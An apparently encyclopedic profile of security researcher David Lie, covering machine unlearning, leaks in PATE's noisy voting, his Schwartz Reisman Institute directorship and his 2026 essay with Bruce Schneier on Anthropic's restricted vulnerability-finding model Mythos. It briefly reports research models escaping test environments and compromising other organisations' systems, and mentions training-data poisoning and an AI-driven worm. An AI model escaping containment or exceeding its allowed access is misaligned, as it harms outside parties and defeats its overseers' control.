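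SISA saves more time by dividing each shard into slices. With ten slices of 1,000 records, the model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the system saves a copy of the model after each stage. If someone deletes a record from the last slice, training can resume from the copy saved after the ninth stage. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, all ten take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work. Repeating only the last stage takes 10 units, but a deletion from the first slice requires all 55. The average over the ten slices is 38.5 units, or 70% of the full amount. Adding more slices brings this down towards two thirds, so slicing can make retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average.

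The researchers tested SISA on datasets that included shopping records (Purchase), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and the large image collection ImageNet. It was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch on Purchase, 2.45 times on SVHN and 1.36 times on ImageNet. These figures are for 20 shards and for deleting about 0.003% of each dataset, or 8, 18 and 39 records respectively. The number of deletions explains most of the difference. Eight random deletions affect about 7 of the 20 shards on average, but 39 affect about 17, which means retraining nearly every model.

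On Purchase and SVHN, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Harder tasks lose more accuracy because each model sees so few examples. ImageNet has 1,000 categories with roughly 1,300 pictures in each, and dividing them among 20 shards leaves about 64 per category in each shard. Starting from models already trained on other data recovered much of the lost accuracy. A company using SISA also has to store all the saved copies and run 20 models for every prediction.

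These speed-ups assume that every record is equally likely to be deleted. The researchers showed that a company could save further work if it knew which records were more likely to be deleted, for example because customers in some countries make more requests, and grouped those records in a few shards. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that SISA's guarantee can fail if people decide what to delete after seeing how the model behaves, because their requests then carry information about the data the models learned from. They proposed adding the kind of noise used in differential privacy to restore a guarantee.

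### Unlearning in large language models

SISA does not suit large language models well. Training one can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars, and a set of models each trained on a twentieth of the text would probably be much worse than one trained on all of it. Deletion is also harder to define, since the same fact about a person may appear in thousands of documents.

Most researchers have therefore turned to approximate methods, which adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. These methods require far less computation than retraining, but they may leave the information in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. The treated models retained on average 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. After the researchers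 compressed the models to 4-bit precision, a routine step for running a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that training with a record and training without it can produce practically the same model. They concluded that an auditor can't tell from the finished model whether a company has deleted the record, and has to examine how the company carried out the unlearning. Papernot was also a coauthor, and Jia had previously worked on SISA.

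In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) also kept data apart. They trained parts of a language model separately on different owners' data and then joined them, so that an owner could later withdraw and take the corresponding part out. This guarantees the removal of a whole dataset, but it can't remove a single document from within one, or anything in the shared model that all the parts start from. For a conventionally trained model, retraining was still the only dependable way to remove data in 2025.

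### What the votes reveal

Papernot had earlier used voting to protect privacy. In PATE, a method he developed with colleagues at Google and elsewhere, many "teacher" models train on separate portions of sensitive data and vote on each answer. The system adds random noise to the vote counts before picking the winner. This provides differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the answers would be almost as likely if any one person's data had been left out.

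*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022), which Lie and Papernot wrote with Wang, Schuster and others, shows that the noise itself causes a leak. Without noise, repeating a query always returns the same answer and reveals only which answer won. Noise sometimes changes the result of a close vote, so an attacker can repeat the query, count the answers and work out how the teachers voted. Like Relocate-Vote, the attack recovers a secret by repeating a permitted operation and counting the results.

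The split of votes can reveal sensitive attributes of the person an input describes, such as race, gender or age. The differential privacy guarantee still holds, because it covers the people in the training data, not the person the input describes. More noise strengthens that guarantee but makes the attack easier, since the answers vary more. A service could limit the damage by storing and repeating its answer to each input, although an attacker might get around this by slightly changing the input each time.

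## Directing the Schwartz Reisman Institute and arguing about AI safety

Lie became director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute on 1 July 2024, for a four-year term. The business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman had funded its creation with a $100 million gift. The institute studies how AI and other new technologies affect society, and its members come from fields ranging from philosophy to computer science. They do research, run workshops and advise governments. In 2026, according to the institute's *What's Happening*, 20 of them contributed to a submission to a federal consultation on AI transparency.

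The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024) lists Lie as one of the institute's first research leads, from 2019, although he announced that appointment only in March 2020. The first director, Gillian Hadfield, stepped down in December 2023, and Kelly Lyons of the Faculty of Information filled in for six months. Hadfield had also held the institute's only endowed chair. The university then created two and gave them to the AI safety researchers Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud. Both were also working at Anthropic, whose decisions Lie would criticise two years later.

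In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Lie said a top priority was to make the institute and the university the main place in Canada, "and perhaps in the world", for research and discussion on AI safety. He thinks AI safety needs several disciplines more than most subjects do, because people from different fields use different words and disagree about what counts as a good outcome. He brought in computer security because, he said, AI systems "may do things – or are already doing things" that nobody expected.

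He did not say which security methods he had in mind, but his own work suggests some. XOM's designers assumed that the operating system was hostile and limited what it could access, and they used a model checker to look for sequences of events they had not thought of. Engineers can likewise confine an AI system and then attack the confinement. But XOM had an exact rule to enforce, that nothing outside a program may read or alter its data. Nobody has an equally exact rule for harmful advice or a badly chosen plan, so security methods are probably better at containing an AI system than at judging what it produces.

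Incidents involving AI systems have since given his warning some support. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems (Holz, *Who checks what AI can do?*). In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which called on developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet by default and to report every containment failure to a new international body. Dan Boneh, who had helped design XOM, signed it. The institute reported that its "leadership and affiliates" had joined the call, but that wording is too vague to show whether Lie endorsed the recommendations.

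When he was appointed, Grosse spoke of mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. Lie spoke at the time about unexpected behaviour and did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was. In *Advancing AI Safety as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute* (Lie, 2024), he said only that he looked forward to improving "our understanding and awareness of AI Safety".

### A project on the whole AI pipeline

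Two weeks into Lie's term, the federal government announced $5.6 million over four years for a project he leads, "An End-to-End Approach to Safe and Secure AI Systems". The money comes from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The Government of Canada's *CSE and NSERC to fund research* (2024) describes a team of 18 researchers at the University of Toronto, Concordia, Waterloo and York. An equal split would give each of them about $78,000 a year, so the grant supports work in many existing labs more than it builds a new one.

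"End-to-end" means that the project covers every stage of making an AI system. The team studies where the data come from, whether anyone has tampered with them, how to clean them and how to protect people's privacy during training. It also studies how to interpret and audit a finished model and formally verify its properties. Taking the stages together helps security because someone who plants false examples in the training data can make a model misbehave in particular circumstances that a test of the finished model may never cover.

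One of the project's goals is to train models where reliable labelled data are scarce, without starting from "untrusted pre-trained foundation models". A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks. Starting from one greatly reduces the need for labelled examples, whose scarcity was also the main constraint in Lie's work on privacy policies. But any flaw or hidden behaviour in the original may carry over, which is an obvious concern for an intelligence agency. The team also aims to make models robust, fair and interpretable, and to write guidelines that help organisations comply with regulations and help auditors check them. The government's announcement sets no milestones for these broad goals. The funding runs until 2028.

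Lie told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that CSE had not traditionally given academics much money, and he saw the grant as a sign of how seriously the government took the subject.

His next public remarks on AI safety were about military uses. In May 2025 he attended a two-day workshop on responsible AI for peace and security at the United Nations in New York, which the UN's disarmament office organised with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In *My thoughts after the United Nations Workshop on Responsible AI*, he wrote that science and engineering degrees should include the responsible development of technology. He gave the example of a Toronto initiative, already used in the computer science department, that adds ethics teaching to existing courses. He called international coordination of these efforts "critically important" and hoped the UN could help achieve it. He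 wrote about education and safer defence applications in general, and did not propose a treaty or any particular limit on weapons.

### The Mythos essay

Lie made a much more specific argument in April 2026, in an essay with Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and well-known writer on security. Schneier was a visiting fellow at Lie's institute, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, and an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Canada's *Globe and Mail* published the essay on 14 April, and the institute reprinted it as *The Mythos Question* (Lie and Schneier, 2026). It also appeared on Schneier's blog on 17 April as *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, and readers replied there.

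The week before, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Instead it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. Mythos produced 181 usable attacks from flaws it found in the Firefox browser, compared with two by Anthropic's previous best model.

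Lie and Schneier wrote that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly, and that it was giving vendors the early warning security researchers had long asked for. But they complained that the public could not judge the company's decision, because Anthropic had published a "highlight reel" of successes.

### The missing false-alarm rate

Lie and Schneier most wanted to know how often Mythos had reported a flaw in sound code, a number Anthropic had not given. The closest figure Anthropic reported was that the model's severity ratings agreed with those of outside contractors for 89% of 198 findings. That figure doesn't cover reports the contractors never received. Lie and Schneier added that, in independent tests of similar models, those that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in code that programmers had already fixed.

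A model with a low error rate can still produce mostly false reports, because sound code is much more common than flawed code. Suppose a model examines 100,000 pieces of code, of which 100 contain a flaw. It catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That makes 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than one report in 20 is real, and someone skilled has to pick out the real ones.

This is a serious problem for defenders, who must understand a report before they change the code, but less of one for attackers, who can often test an attack on their own copy of the software and discard it if it fails. The 181 attacks on Firefox are just as usable no matter how many other attempts failed. Anthropic could therefore have been right to hold Mythos back even if most of its raw reports were wrong. If the public knew the false-alarm rate, they would know how much expert labour the model still needs,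 which affects how many people could misuse it, but they still wouldn't know whether the model is dangerous.

In April, a reader of Schneier's blog objected that no flood of critical fixes had appeared. In May, Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities and had fixed them. This makes it hard to dismiss the model as marketing, but it is another count of successes and does not include how many false reports Mozilla's engineers had to read.

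For several months, Lie's team had also held back the code for its attack on AMD's processors. But when the team published, it reported the failures and the conditions the attack required, which let other researchers judge how much the flaw mattered.

### Software outside the big companies

Lie and Schneier also argued in the essay that some software gets more attention than the rest. Language models work best on material like their training data, which for code means popular open-source projects, browsers and the Linux kernel. The companies with early access to Mythos make or depend on much of this software. Lie and Schneier expected Mythos to be weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks, which Anthropic's engineers also know least about. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could supply the missing expertise and use the model for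 the rest of the work. They therefore wanted "broader, structured access" for academics and for specialists in these fields, so that defenders could combine the model with the same expertise.

They offered no test results for Mythos on specialised software, so the weakness is a reasonable guess based on how language models generally behave. The argument also holds only if the attacker has Mythos or something like it. As long as Anthropic restricts the model, an outsider with deep knowledge of insulin pumps can't use it. The danger comes from theft, misuse by someone with access, or other models becoming as capable.

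Other models seem to have caught up quickly. Lie and Schneier mentioned that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Anyone repeating a published find already knows there is something to look for, which weakens this evidence. But in May Schneier cited a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, was about as capable as Mythos. This strengthens the case for helping specialists, because their opponents may already have the tools. It also makes access to Mythos less important, because the specialists could use the public model too.

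One reader asked whether finding bugs in medical devices or industrial controls, which are often badly insecure already, requires an AI as good as Mythos. If ordinary tools are enough, what these fields lack is the people and money to fix the bugs. Schneier made a related point in May, warning that many systems can't receive software updates and many others never get them. Finding more flaws in a medical device that nobody can fix may help attackers more than patients.

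The other reader, who signed as Steve, pointed out that Lie and Schneier had not discussed the risk of wider access, and asked what would happen once professors shared the model with their graduate students. Each additional user adds an account that could be stolen and a person who might misuse the model. Lie and Schneier did write that greater transparency "doesn't necessarily mean making powerful models like Claude Mythos widely available", and giving vetted researchers access is much more limited than a public release. But they didn't say who would vet the researchers, how many there should be or what they could do with the flaws they found. Wider access has to improve defence enough to outweigh the added risk, and Lie and Schneier give no way of estimating either.

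### Who decides what gets defended first?

The essay's main objection is political. By choosing who could use Mythos, Anthropic also chose which parts of the world's infrastructure would get protection first. Lie and Schneier observed that the company, with limited staff and expertise, will miss things. If it misses a flaw in a hospital's software, patients who had no part in the decision will suffer. They concluded that such technology "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators". Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* similarly argues that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back and no government could have stopped a release.

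Somebody still has to choose which systems come first. As another reader remarked, this is true of all triage, and a public body with the same limited supply of experts would also have to leave some systems until later. A public body could add a duty to give reasons and a way for those at the back of the queue to object, but it might also be slow. Lie and Schneier expected regulation eventually but thought it would be hard to get right and would need long consultation, while one of their readers doubted that legislators could keep up with models that change within months.

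They therefore proposed "something simpler" for the short term, greater transparency, with three parts:

- independent audits, under frameworks that countries coordinate globally
- mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures
- funded access for researchers in universities and civil society

The second proposal is the strongest. A company could publish its model's false-alarm rate for different kinds of software without revealing any unpatched flaws, and those figures would directly address the essay's first complaint. But the proposals are less simple than Lie and Schneier suggested. Disclosure would be mandatory only if a law or regulator required it, and a global auditing framework could take years to negotiate. Auditors and researchers could show that Anthropic had chosen badly, but under all three proposals the company would still make the decision. Funded access would also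 benefit university researchers like Lie, which is a reason to examine that proposal closely but not to reject it.

Aggregate figures would be less useful for a single serious discovery. Suppose a model found a weakness in the cryptography that protects online banking. Publishing the method before banks had switched to a stronger algorithm would help thieves, and the public could not judge from a false-alarm rate whether the claim was true. An independent auditor with access to the secret details could check the claim.

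A month later, writing without Lie, Schneier was harsher. He wrote that Mythos was very expensive to run, that Anthropic did not appear to have the resources for a general release, and that hints of dangerous abilities could raise the company's valuation. His essay with Lie contains no such accusation.

### Governments and companies after April 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's model Fable. Washington evidently had more power over these models than Just Security had supposed in April. Executives and technical leaders from the US and allied countries responded to the restriction with the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked officials to lift export control directives on both Fable and Mythos and to adopt an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. Their complaint was much like the one Lie and Schneier had made about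 Anthropic, which suggests that moving a decision from a company to a government doesn't by itself make the evidence public.

Testing raised the same problem. In August, Londoño (2026) wrote that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary tests of the most advanced models. Testing under unpublished rules might still catch dangerous models, but outsiders could not tell whether the tests were any good. Granados Hernández argued that London was the best place for an independent appraisal for now, because both Washington and Brussels respect Britain's institute.

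More than 100 companies also backed wider access by signing OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that there was little time left to strengthen defences. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* reported that the signatories wanted leading AI companies to provide "responsible model access", funding and training. This resembles part of what Lie and Schneier had proposed, but leaves the companies to decide what responsible access means.

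In September, Nicolas Papernot, Lie's collaborator on machine unlearning, argued for outside testing of AI models. In the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (2026), he said that people were trusting AI companies when they should have proof. Cryptography could let a company prove facts about its model without revealing trade secrets, but it was still too expensive to use at scale. He suggested that universities test powerful models in contained environments and report what they find. This would reduce the danger Steve had raised, because researchers could study a model without taking it back to their own labs. Papernot also thought that spending on basic protections, such as stronger authentication, would be easier than hoping for a sophisticated AI defence. In June, his lab had shown that freely available models could power a worm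 that changed its strategy as it spread from machine to machine, so restricting the best models would not stop such an attack.
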